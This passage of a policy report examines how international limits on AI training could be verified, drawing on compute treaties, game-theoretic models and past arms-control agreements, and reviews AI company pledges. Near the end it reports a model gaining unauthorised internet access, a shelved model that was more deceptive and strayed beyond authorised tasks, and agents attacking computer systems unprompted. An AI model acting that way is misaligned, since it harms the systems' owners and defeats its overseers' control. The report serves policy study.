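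MIRI researchers have also drafted a treaty that would limit chips, training runs and research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would have prohibited it.

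Scher and colleagues set these thresholds low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. Inspectors could be certain that a model stayed below a threshold and still not know whether it was safe. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) leaves that problem to separate research.

### Counting chips and visiting data centres

The simplest checks need no new technology. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says these inspections could start immediately if countries let the inspectors in. Tracking new chips is also fairly practical because few factories make them.

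Finding chips that a country has not declared is harder. Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. They would also ban keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

They argue that tracking only new chips would not be enough, even if these soon outnumbered the old ones, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. For example, a search that found 99 percent of ten million chips would still miss 100,000. Those chips could also be divided among smaller, less conspicuous buildings. Harack and colleagues start from the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.

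Governments can do some of this checking without a rival's permission. Satellites and spies can give them a broad picture of the rival's investment in computing and electricity, but Harack and colleagues find that these methods reveal little about what the computers are doing.

### Checking what the chips compute

An inspector standing next to a server cannot see whether it is training a new model or running an old one. Baker and colleagues divide the problem into two checks. The inspector has to confirm that the data centre has accurately described the work it declares, and that its chips are not doing anything else.

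*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design published by MIRI, shows how this could work. Devices called network taps copy the data passing between the owner's servers and the outside. An auditing environment, which both sides can inspect, later repeats some of the declared computations and compares the results with the recorded data. It gives the inspectors a report in a format agreed in advance, so they learn whether the declaration was true without seeing the model or the data.

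The auditors would need to repeat only a sample of the tasks. Suppose they repeat a random 1 percent, and repeating a task always exposes a false declaration. A secret project that falsely declared ten tasks would have a 10 percent chance of being discovered, while one that falsely declared 300 would have a 95 percent chance. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* sets a similar goal, that any evasion would very probably be detected or be too small to matter. But the calculation fails if the owner can keep some of the work out of the record.

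Sensors that measure a chip's power use could help expose such unrecorded work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a way to detect undeclared training from the electric current a chip draws. The method compares the current with a reference recording, so a country that could corrupt the recording could defeat the test.

A cruder approach is to make large-scale training physically difficult. Scher and colleagues' full draft would allow inspectors to slow the connections between chips. Training a large model requires many chips to exchange data constantly, while running an existing model requires much less data exchange.

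All of these methods give inspectors access to places where a country may keep commercial or military secrets. For the most sensitive sites, the draft suggests more automated checks and fewer visits by foreigners. MIRI's report on verification mechanisms recommends building AI data centres away from military installations.

### Interviews, whistleblowers and spies

People who work on a secret project can reveal it without special equipment. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification, alongside three technical ones. They argue that each of the six could eventually provide meaningful evidence on its own. The table lists the main methods and their current state.

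| Method | Could it start now? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and site inspections | Yes, with access | Undeclared sites |
| National intelligence | Yes | Unclear effectiveness, and hard for others to confirm |
| Staff interviews | Yes | People who can lie convincingly |
| Whistleblower programmes | Yes | Small, loyal teams |
| Network taps and repeated computations | No, needs development | Work that bypasses the taps |
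| Power sensors and records of training runs | No, needs development | Records or data designed to deceive |
| Security features inside chips | Partly, since some chips have them | Untrusted manufacturers and insecure older chips |

Researchers disagree about how soon the technical methods could be ready. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody can verify rules about data-centre computations today, but that countries could do so after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues give no date, and expect countries to be able to get around the technical layers until there is substantial progress. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out that, in the meantime, rules based on training computation rely on developers to report how much they use.

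Effort appears to be increasing. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that over 100 researchers and engineers met in May to work on the problem, and the Institute for Progress has called for a fully verifiable data centre. But *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a non-specialist, reports that the tools were still not ready in December 2026. A treaty to pause training immediately would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres, including those that only run existing models. Better tools would allow the data centres to reopen, making a pause much cheaper.

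### Why better algorithms are harder to see

A few researchers running small experiments may be enough to find a new algorithm. Once they have found it, they can copy it anywhere, and no inspector can count the copies. As algorithms improve, limits on chips and training runs become less effective every year, even if everybody obeys them.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, few enough that developers could reach it without the coalition's approval. They could also do it with the 16 chips that the draft allows outside monitored sites. At half their rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, these chips would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations but about two weeks for 10²².

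Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven, a gain equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. If a secret project made a discovery like that, its rivals might have no warning.

For these reasons the draft would restrict research as well as hardware. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for governments to interview them and watch for suspicious changes in their work. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had done prohibited research.

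This check works only on research that somebody uses in a monitored training run. A country could store discoveries and use them all at once in a breakout. Automation would make the research even harder to detect, because a project run largely by AI systems would employ fewer people who could report it.

### How likely does detection have to be?

The chance of detection needed to deter a breakout depends on what the cheat could gain and lose. Suppose that a secret breakout would gain a country *V* if its rivals missed it, and cost it *C* if they caught it in time, both compared with keeping to the agreement. If the chance of timely detection is *q*, the country expects to gain (1 − *q*)*V* − *qC*. It has nothing to gain from cheating when

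*q* ≥ *V*/(*V* + *C*)

With *V* = 10 and *C* = 40, a 20 percent chance of detection is enough. If *C* falls to 10, because the rivals' response would be weaker, the chance has to be 50 percent. Gan's threshold of 32 percent comes from the same calculation, with *V* = 0.7 and *C* = 1.5.

Combining several weak methods can make detection much more likely. If three independent methods each have a 20 percent chance of finding a violation in time, the chance that at least one will is 49 percent. But methods often fail for the same reason. A small and loyal team may defeat both interviews and whistleblower programmes, and none of the devices that inspectors have installed elsewhere will detect chips in an undeclared building.

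A country that was cheating might refuse to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat such a refusal as a violation, so inspectors may also be able to act without finding the secret project itself.

In the formula, a discovery that comes too late counts as a miss. The rivals have to notice the violation, agree on what it means and carry out a response before the cheater gains its advantage. The response window is the time they have to do this, and Gan argues that it shrinks during a pause.

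### Why agreements have a clock

In Gan's main example, two countries, one six months behind the other, pause AI development for 36 months. If the follower secretly resumed research as soon as the pause began, it would catch up with the paused leader in 12 months. Catching up would take twice as long as the original lag because 81 percent of the follower's early progress would come from learning what the leader already knew, and it would have less left to learn as it drew closer.

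Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year. A follower that cheats later starts from the same capability but has more chips, so it catches up sooner. It would need 8.6 months to catch up if it started cheating one year into the pause, and 5.74 months if it started two years in. Inspectors who took ten months to find a secret project would be in time if the project began at the start of the pause, but too late if it began a year later.

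If inspectors took 31 months on average to find a secret project, they would have a 32 percent chance of finding it within the first 12 months, which is just enough to deter the follower. After two years of the pause, they would have only a 17 percent chance of finding it within 5.74 months, and the follower would gain by cheating.

The countries could pay for better monitoring, but in Gan's model, halving the average time to discover a violation doubles the cost. Racing is worth 1 to each country and cooperating is worth 1.5 more, so each would rather race than spend more than 1.5 on monitoring.

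| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Longest average time to discovery that still deters | Value of cooperating, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 0.70 |

Cooperation therefore stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. The leader is still just as far ahead at that point, so nothing visible has changed. The next table shows how this date moves if one part of the example changes.

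| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| A country needs two months to restart its research | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Cannot start |

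Matching the leader's safety research makes the follower's programme less dangerous, so both countries gain more from cooperating and have less reason to cheat. Cheaper monitoring might preserve the agreement for longer than the table suggests. After month 31.8 the follower no longer has time to catch up before the planned restart, so Gan's game does not apply.

The numbers are illustrative inputs, and Gan does not present the dates as forecasts. One weakness is the assumption that a cheat wins once it overtakes the paused leader. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses top human scientists. How soon a cheat overtakes therefore matters only if even a temporary lead is valuable, for example because a country could use it to attack.

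How long cooperation can hold also depends on how dangerous the race is. The payoffs above assume a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race. With the 80 percent chance in Gan's simulation, the leader's threat to restart would not be believable until 6.1 months of safety research had made racing safer. Cooperation could then hold only until month 10.4.

Gan also measures the burden of monitoring only in resources. A government may worry more about the secrets that inspectors could learn, and could reject an agreement for that reason even if it had ample resources for monitoring.

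### Would Plan A's five-year pause hold?

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, published *Plan A*, a scenario that includes a much longer pause. *Plan A* recommends that the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They would keep advancing AI under shared limits, pause in 2035 when it reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. The plan would also make all AI research public and, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports, spread power across more companies and countries.

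Under Plan A, both governments would control the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move them to data centres that each side could audit. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the plan, writes in *Introducing Plan A* that its developers expect to find 98.5 percent of existing chips. They calculate that a country that hid the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

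Gan's equation for research progress gives a similar result. A hidden project with 1.5 percent of the computing power that a leading country has at the start of a pause would need almost 12 years to make the progress that country could make in one year at full speed. This assumes that the project cannot get more computing power and devotes the usual share of it to research.

The chips in the audited data centres are a greater danger, because their number would keep growing. In Gan's main example, cooperation fails less than a third of the way through a five-year pause. In a second version, with slower AI progress and a planned pause of six years, cooperation lasts 19.1 months, or 27.8 months if both countries do the same safety research.

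Plan A would probably leave even less time to respond, because public research would bring the two countries closer together. Gan has a separate formula for countries with equal capability and computing power. If a secret project begun at the start of the pause would need 12 months to gain a decisive lead, one begun five years later would need only about 16 days. To deter such a project, inspectors would have to be able to find it within six weeks on average, and monitoring would have to cost about a thirteenth of what Gan assumes.

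That may be less demanding than it sounds, because Gan's assumption that faster detection costs proportionally more suits human inspectors better than automatic sensors, which could report unusual activity within hours at little extra cost. If the sensors worked, a country would struggle to use its audited chips in secret and would have only the few it had hidden. Interviews and occasional visits are unlikely to be fast enough, so the plan depends on the technical methods that are not yet ready.

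A country could also break the agreement openly by expelling the inspectors and using all its chips for research. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, Larsen (2026), who co-wrote Plan A, acknowledges Tom Davidson's criticism that the plan builds up "dry tinder" in this way. Rivals would learn of an open breakout immediately, but they would have to restart almost as fast. Larsen suggests a version that mainly limits computing power instead of algorithms, which would also be easier to enforce.

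In Gan's model, if both countries froze their computing power, a follower would gain no advantage by waiting to cheat, because it would have no more chips later than it had at the start. But Plan A relies on rapid growth in computing power for many of its economic benefits. The scenario also pauses at a more advanced stage than Gan's example. In Gan's model, AI at the level of top experts does research ten times as fast with the same computing power, so a breakout from that stage could succeed sooner than these estimates suggest.

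Making research public would reveal many of the algorithmic advances that inspectors would otherwise miss, but a hidden project could use them all. Alexander expects that better chips and algorithms will eventually make dangerous AI possible on a university laboratory's hardware, at which point neither side could trust an agreement. The plan is therefore to finish the necessary safety research within a decade or two.

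Alexander says the monitoring technology could be ready in one or two years, and discloses having recommended grants to organisations developing it. That timeline would be soon enough for an agreement in 2029. Harack and colleagues estimate five years, so for the technology to be ready by 2029, the serious effort would have had to begin in 2024.

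## What do past agreements to limit a technology show?

In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only slightly more than the number of wars between states. One might expect more, because rivals who disarm equally can keep the same balance of power and save money.

### Why inspection can prevent a deal

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states rarely agree to limit arms because of a "transparency–security trade-off." A state could remove its rivals' fear of secret cheating by letting in enough inspectors, but inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also learn how to attack the country they are inspecting.

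In their model, one country may arm secretly, and the other may respond by attacking or by arming too. A secret effort costs *k* and has a chance λ of succeeding in each period. If it has not yet succeeded, the other country detects it with probability τ. A payoff one period away is worth δ times a payoff today. *S* is what the two countries save by avoiding conflict, and *G* is what a successful cheat gains compared with being caught. Spies and satellites alone are enough for a deal if

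δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

Suppose *k* is 0.1, λ is 10 percent, δ is 0.95, *S* is 2 and *G* is 10. The chance of detection then has to be at least 39 percent. If spies and satellites give only a 20 percent chance, the countries need inspections.

Inspections add a second condition. The inspecting country must not learn so much that it would rather attack than keep the deal. Suppose peace is worth 20 to the two countries together, while an immediate conflict would give the inspecting country 13 and the other 5. The table applies Coe and Vaynman's formulas to inspections that reveal few or many military secrets.

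| Value of conflict that shifts to the inspecting country for each extra 10 points of detection | Lowest detection that deters cheating | Highest detection that is safe to allow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 41% | 75% | A deal is possible |
| 0.8 | 53% | 34% | No deal is possible |

A deal is therefore possible if spies and satellites can check compliance, or if inspectors can do so without learning much else. *The Manhattan Trap* cites work by Vaynman and Volpe on technologies with both military and civilian uses. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two uses are hard to tell apart, and they learn more secrets when the technology is widely used. The paper concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but that a limit on building superintelligence could work without an ideal balance between transparency and security.

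Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's starkest case. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that protected him. Inspectors had good reason to investigate that office because it had also hidden the weapons programmes, but Saddam had grounds to refuse, since the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his refusal as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Even full access would have had to be permanent, because Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended.

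Coe and Vaynman also study the great powers between the world wars and the superpowers during the Cold War. The arms races in their three cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, though the trade-off may have caused only part of that spending.

### Seven agreements compared

The table compares seven agreements, including two outside arms control.

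| Agreement | How others checked it | What slowed or stopped | Where effort moved | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Spies and newspapers | Battleship building | Cruisers and aircraft carriers | Expired in 1936, after Japan gave notice |
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Satellites | Growth in missile launchers | More warheads on each missile | Expired in 1977 |
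| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Satellites | Missile defences | Research on new defences | The United States left in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Inspectors and satellites | Land-based missiles of intermediate range | Missiles on ships and aircraft | The United States left in 2019 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No inspections | Open weapons programmes | Secret Soviet laboratories | Still in force |
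| Recombinant-DNA moratorium, 1974–75 | Scientists' knowledge of each other's work | Some genetic experiments | Experiments outside the ban | Safety rules replaced it |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | National reports and air measurements | Production of chemicals that damage the ozone layer | Substitutes | Still in force |

### Battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty fixed the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75. It also limited each new battleship to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. The treaty needed no inspectors because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty accepted that spies would miss small breaches of the tonnage limit, but thought such breaches would matter little.

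The same powers failed to limit armies and air forces. A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, so only inspectors could have checked a limit. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would reveal how few supplies it had. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

The treaty slowed spending on battleships for more than a decade, but the navies competed in other ships. It capped the size of each cruiser but not the number, so the navies built cruisers up to the size limit. A conference in 1927 failed to agree on a total, and a second treaty set one in 1930. The navies also converted unfinished hulls into aircraft carriers, within a separate limit for carriers. Two of the Japanese conversions, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, later took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

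Checking allowed each navy to stop building battleships under the Washington Naval Treaty without fearing a surprise, but it could not make Japan accept a smaller fleet permanently. Japanese naval officers who resented the treaty's fleet ratio gained influence, and the treaty gave Japan no reason to stay. In 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave, so its rivals had plenty of warning.

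### Missiles that satellites could count

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both superpowers' missile forces and checking the freeze with inspectors. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately doubted that they could accept the inspections either. In 1972 the two countries signed the SALT I agreements, which relied on satellites to check compliance. They also agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites or to hide weapons from them.

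Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the change. But satellites had already disproved the missile gap in 1961, and the Soviet Union's position had also improved since 1964. A freeze then would have left it far behind, but by 1972 it had caught up in the number of missiles. The Soviet Union probably needed both a reliable way to check compliance and a limit that did not keep it behind.

The interim agreement limited launchers because satellites could count silos and submarines but not the missiles inside them. Both countries then put several warheads on each missile, so their warheads multiplied while the number of launchers stayed within the limits. *Why Arms Control?* (Wolfsthal, 2020) argues that such pacts kept the nuclear race from getting worse. That may be true, but launcher counts alone are not enough to establish it.

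The ABM Treaty held more firmly. It allowed each side two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, later reduced to one, and the United States closed its only site in 1976. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in a location the treaty did not allow. The Soviet Union admitted the violation only in 1989, but the United States stayed in the treaty throughout the dispute. It left in 2002 because it wanted defences against other countries' missiles.

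### Inspectors at a missile factory

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Satellites could not keep track of these missiles because their launchers could move at night. In the first round of talks, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", but then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right to visit American factories. Critics called the demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have opened even a breakfast cereal plant to Soviet inspectors.

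The second round produced a narrower solution. One Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25, which had identical first stages. American engineers developed an X-ray sensor for the factory gate that could measure the second stage through the missile's container, so inspectors could tell which missile was leaving without seeing how the permitted one worked. Soviet leaders also concluded that their generals resisted inspection more to hide incompetence than to protect military strength.

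The sensor was ready partly because the US Defense Department had asked for ideas in late 1983, after the first talks collapsed. Work on specific designs began in 1986, a year before the treaty. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recommends similar preparation for AI. Governments would develop secure, affordable inspection methods that protect secrets, and build a partial system they could expand quickly once they had the political will. Baker expects that, with such preparation, the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those that nuclear treaties overcame.

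The two sides did not need to trust each other first. Vaynman argues that uncertainty about a rival's intentions can make an agreement more likely. A government that is certain its rival will cheat will not negotiate, but if political upheaval makes it less certain, a strictly monitored deal may be worth the risk. In 1987 American officials disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders really intended to cooperate, and Soviet officials were trying to work out what President Reagan's weakened position at home meant.

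By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty. Continued inspections might not have prevented this, because inspectors had monitored the exits of one factory and visited declared sites, and a new missile could be built elsewhere. The United States also complained that China, which had never signed the treaty, was free to build the missiles it banned.

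### A ban that nobody could inspect

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development and possession of biological weapons but created no inspection body. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action. Within about two years of signing, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that helped hide a programme employing tens of thousands of people.

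In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth but had no right to investigate. The scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme became clear only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, by which time it had been hidden for more than 15 years.

Inspections might have exposed Soviet cheating and also calmed Soviet fears. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the United States had a secret programme too. He changed his mind in 1991, when he visited former American weapons sites and found them abandoned.

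*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a review of nuclear, chemical, biological and export-control agreements, describes verification as essential for judging compliance. Yet governments did not add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention even after they learned of the Soviet programme. Vaccine laboratories use much of the same equipment as weapons laboratories, so inspectors would need close access to tell them apart. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it would expose biodefence and commercial secrets without reliably catching cheats.

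### A pause that scientists kept

In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. One of their worries was that the experiments could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. The following February, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety precautions that depended on the risk of each experiment.

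No published research is known to have broken the moratorium. It was short and narrow, and few laboratories had the skills to do the forbidden experiments. Scientists also had little to gain from cheating, because they could get credit for a forbidden experiment only by publishing it, which would have exposed them.

This protection did not cover secret research. During the same years, the Soviet government was building laboratories to use the new genetic methods for weapons, and no outsider could check their work. Informal discipline also sometimes failed when the race was closer. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, competing to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of DNA that the US authorities had not yet certified. The scientists destroyed the result and repeated the work with approved material, and a journalist reported the breach later that year.

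### How the Montreal Protocol changed the incentives

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were common in refrigerators and aerosol cans until scientists found that they destroy the ozone layer. Every country benefits from a healthy ozone layer, even if it keeps making CFCs, so each had a reason to let others stop first.

The Montreal Protocol changed this calculation by restricting trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. In the prisoner's dilemma at the start of this report, a penalty of 2 for racing alone would cut that payoff from 5 to 3. Mutual restraint pays 4, so the game would become an assurance game. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes, which made restraint cheaper, and from 1990 richer countries helped poorer ones pay for the change. The first version required only a 50 percent cut in CFCs. As substitutes improved, governments agreed to phase CFCs out completely, and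 every country eventually joined.

Under the Montreal Protocol, countries report their own production of ozone-depleting chemicals, but scientists can check the world total by measuring the air, which reveals no military secrets. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again by 2019. It took more than five years to report the increase, which was tolerable because the ozone layer responds slowly, but that would be far too long for a country that feared its rival could break an AI treaty and pull ahead within months.

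Here too, the solution created a new problem, because some of the substitutes are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those as well.

### Do states sign only what they already meant to do?

Compliance can be a misleading measure of a treaty's success, because states may have other reasons to comply. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, so the treaty cannot explain why it stopped. The naval powers were short of money after the First World War and might have built fewer battleships even without a treaty. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and American advantage together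 in the ABM Treaty. A state that gains from a treaty in several ways is likely to keep it even without inspectors.

This selection problem also affects statistics. Suppose that 90 of 100 countries have no interest in nuclear weapons, and 80 of those sign a treaty against them. The other ten all pursue nuclear weapons, and two of them sign the treaty but keep trying. About 2 percent of members then pursue the weapons, compared with 44 percent of nonmembers, even though the treaty has changed no country's behavior.

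The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is the most-studied example. Its members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, six of 13 quantitative studies linked the treaty to less proliferation, and the other seven had mixed or insignificant results.

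Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) tried to reduce the selection problem. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year and compared similar countries inside and outside it. They put the chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year at 6.65 percent for a country outside the treaty and 1.14 percent for a member. CSIS calls this the most credible statistical answer so far. An unmeasured difference between the groups would have to be quite large to reverse the result. But the most important difference is how much a government wants the bomb, which governments have good reason to hide.

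The record of treaties on other subjects is less encouraging. Across 82 of the better studies, only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Enforcement was the only design feature that showed potential to make other treaties, including those on security, more effective.

### After someone finds a violation

Nuclear inspections have a strong record. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, no country has built nuclear weapons while under the NPT's safeguards. But inspectors can only report what they find. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* points out that neither the treaty nor the IAEA has the power to enforce the rules. North Korea withdrew from the treaty before testing a bomb in 2006.

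Sceptics think governments will often fail to respond to violations. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research organisation, argues that the United States tends to overlook violations to protect the negotiating process, and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The Krasnoyarsk radar case partly supports this. The United States stayed in the treaty, but it accused the Soviet Union publicly, and the Soviet Union eventually gave way.

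Punishment also depends on who the violator is. The book *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022) finds that countries belonging to more of the agreements around the NPT are less likely to face severe penalties for breaking the rules. It also finds that states are more likely to cheat when they have seen more violations by others. Ignoring a violation can therefore weaken a treaty even if the violation has little military importance. The Montreal Protocol's drafters avoided part of this problem by writing the trade restrictions into the agreement from the start, so governments did not have to negotiate a new penalty for each country that stayed out.

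## What restraint have AI companies and governments promised, and how much of it can be checked?

By December 2026, AI companies had paused training, shelved a model, let in outside evaluators and signed an accord at the White House. But none had accepted a limit on its progress that rivals could check, with a penalty for breaking it.

| Restraint | Whom it binds | Who checks | What follows a breach |
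|---|---|---|---|
| Safety policies | The company that writes each one | Mostly the company | Possible fines in California, but the company can rewrite its policy |
| OpenAI's pauses, August and September 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI | No set penalty |
| *Pacing the Frontier* statement, July 2026 | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | METR and other outside groups | Bad publicity |
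| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies, voluntarily | Internal teams and outside auditors | No legal penalty |
| Bills before Congress | AI developers, if one passes | A new federal regulator | The government could block a model |
| Common limits based on perplexity | Nobody yet | Not specified | Not specified |
| International speed limit | Nobody yet | Not specified | Not specified |

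### Promises that depend on rivals

A safety policy sets out the precautions a company will take as its models become more capable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) let the company relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. In August 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules.

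Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) committed the company to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than it could make them safe. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. According to Time's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), the company instead promised a delay only if it both considered itself the leader of the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

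A conditional promise can be sensible, since in Fudenberg and Koh's model a firm that promises to pace itself whatever its rival does encourages the rival to race ahead. But the company itself judges whether the condition applies. Anthropic would have to guess how far its rivals had come in private, and it could always conclude that it was not clearly ahead. OpenAI's condition was easier to check because it depended on a public release. But if every company promises only to be a little safer than the least careful one, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

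California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives such policies some legal force. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. They can change the framework, and even weaken it, without being fined if they publish the new version and their reasons.

### OpenAI's pauses and a shelved model

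OpenAI has twice gone further than its written policy by pausing work. Axios reported that on 18 August 2026 the company announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. From 20 September to 1 October, it paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI described this second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) and later said it came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

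OpenAI paused each time because of its own accidents, regardless of what its rivals did. The pauses show that a company will sometimes stop alone when the danger comes from its own systems, much as the leading firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model slows down on its own once the hazard is high enough. They are weaker evidence that a company would stop for long while its rivals continued. The second pause lasted 11 days and had no effect that customers could see. Two days after it began, OpenAI released the two cheaper versions of GPT-6, within hours of Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 5.5.

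OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on 28 September that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. It was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks that users had authorised. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited about a month longer for a new model. Outsiders could see that GPT-6.1 was not on sale, but they could not tell whether OpenAI was still using it internally.

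### From a statement to a plan

In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by AI company employees, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to slow automated AI development. It now has 1,386 signatories, including Amodei, Kaplan and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

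The statement is not binding, but it may have changed what the signatories believe about each other. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. In an assurance game, a player who learns that its rivals also want to stop has more reason to do so. A signature is only weak evidence that a company wants to stop, however, because a company that intended to keep racing could also let its staff sign.

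On 12 September, Amodei (2026) published a more detailed plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for acting now. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

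Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators permanent access. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and evaluators would confirm that they had, but Amodei does not propose to halt training.

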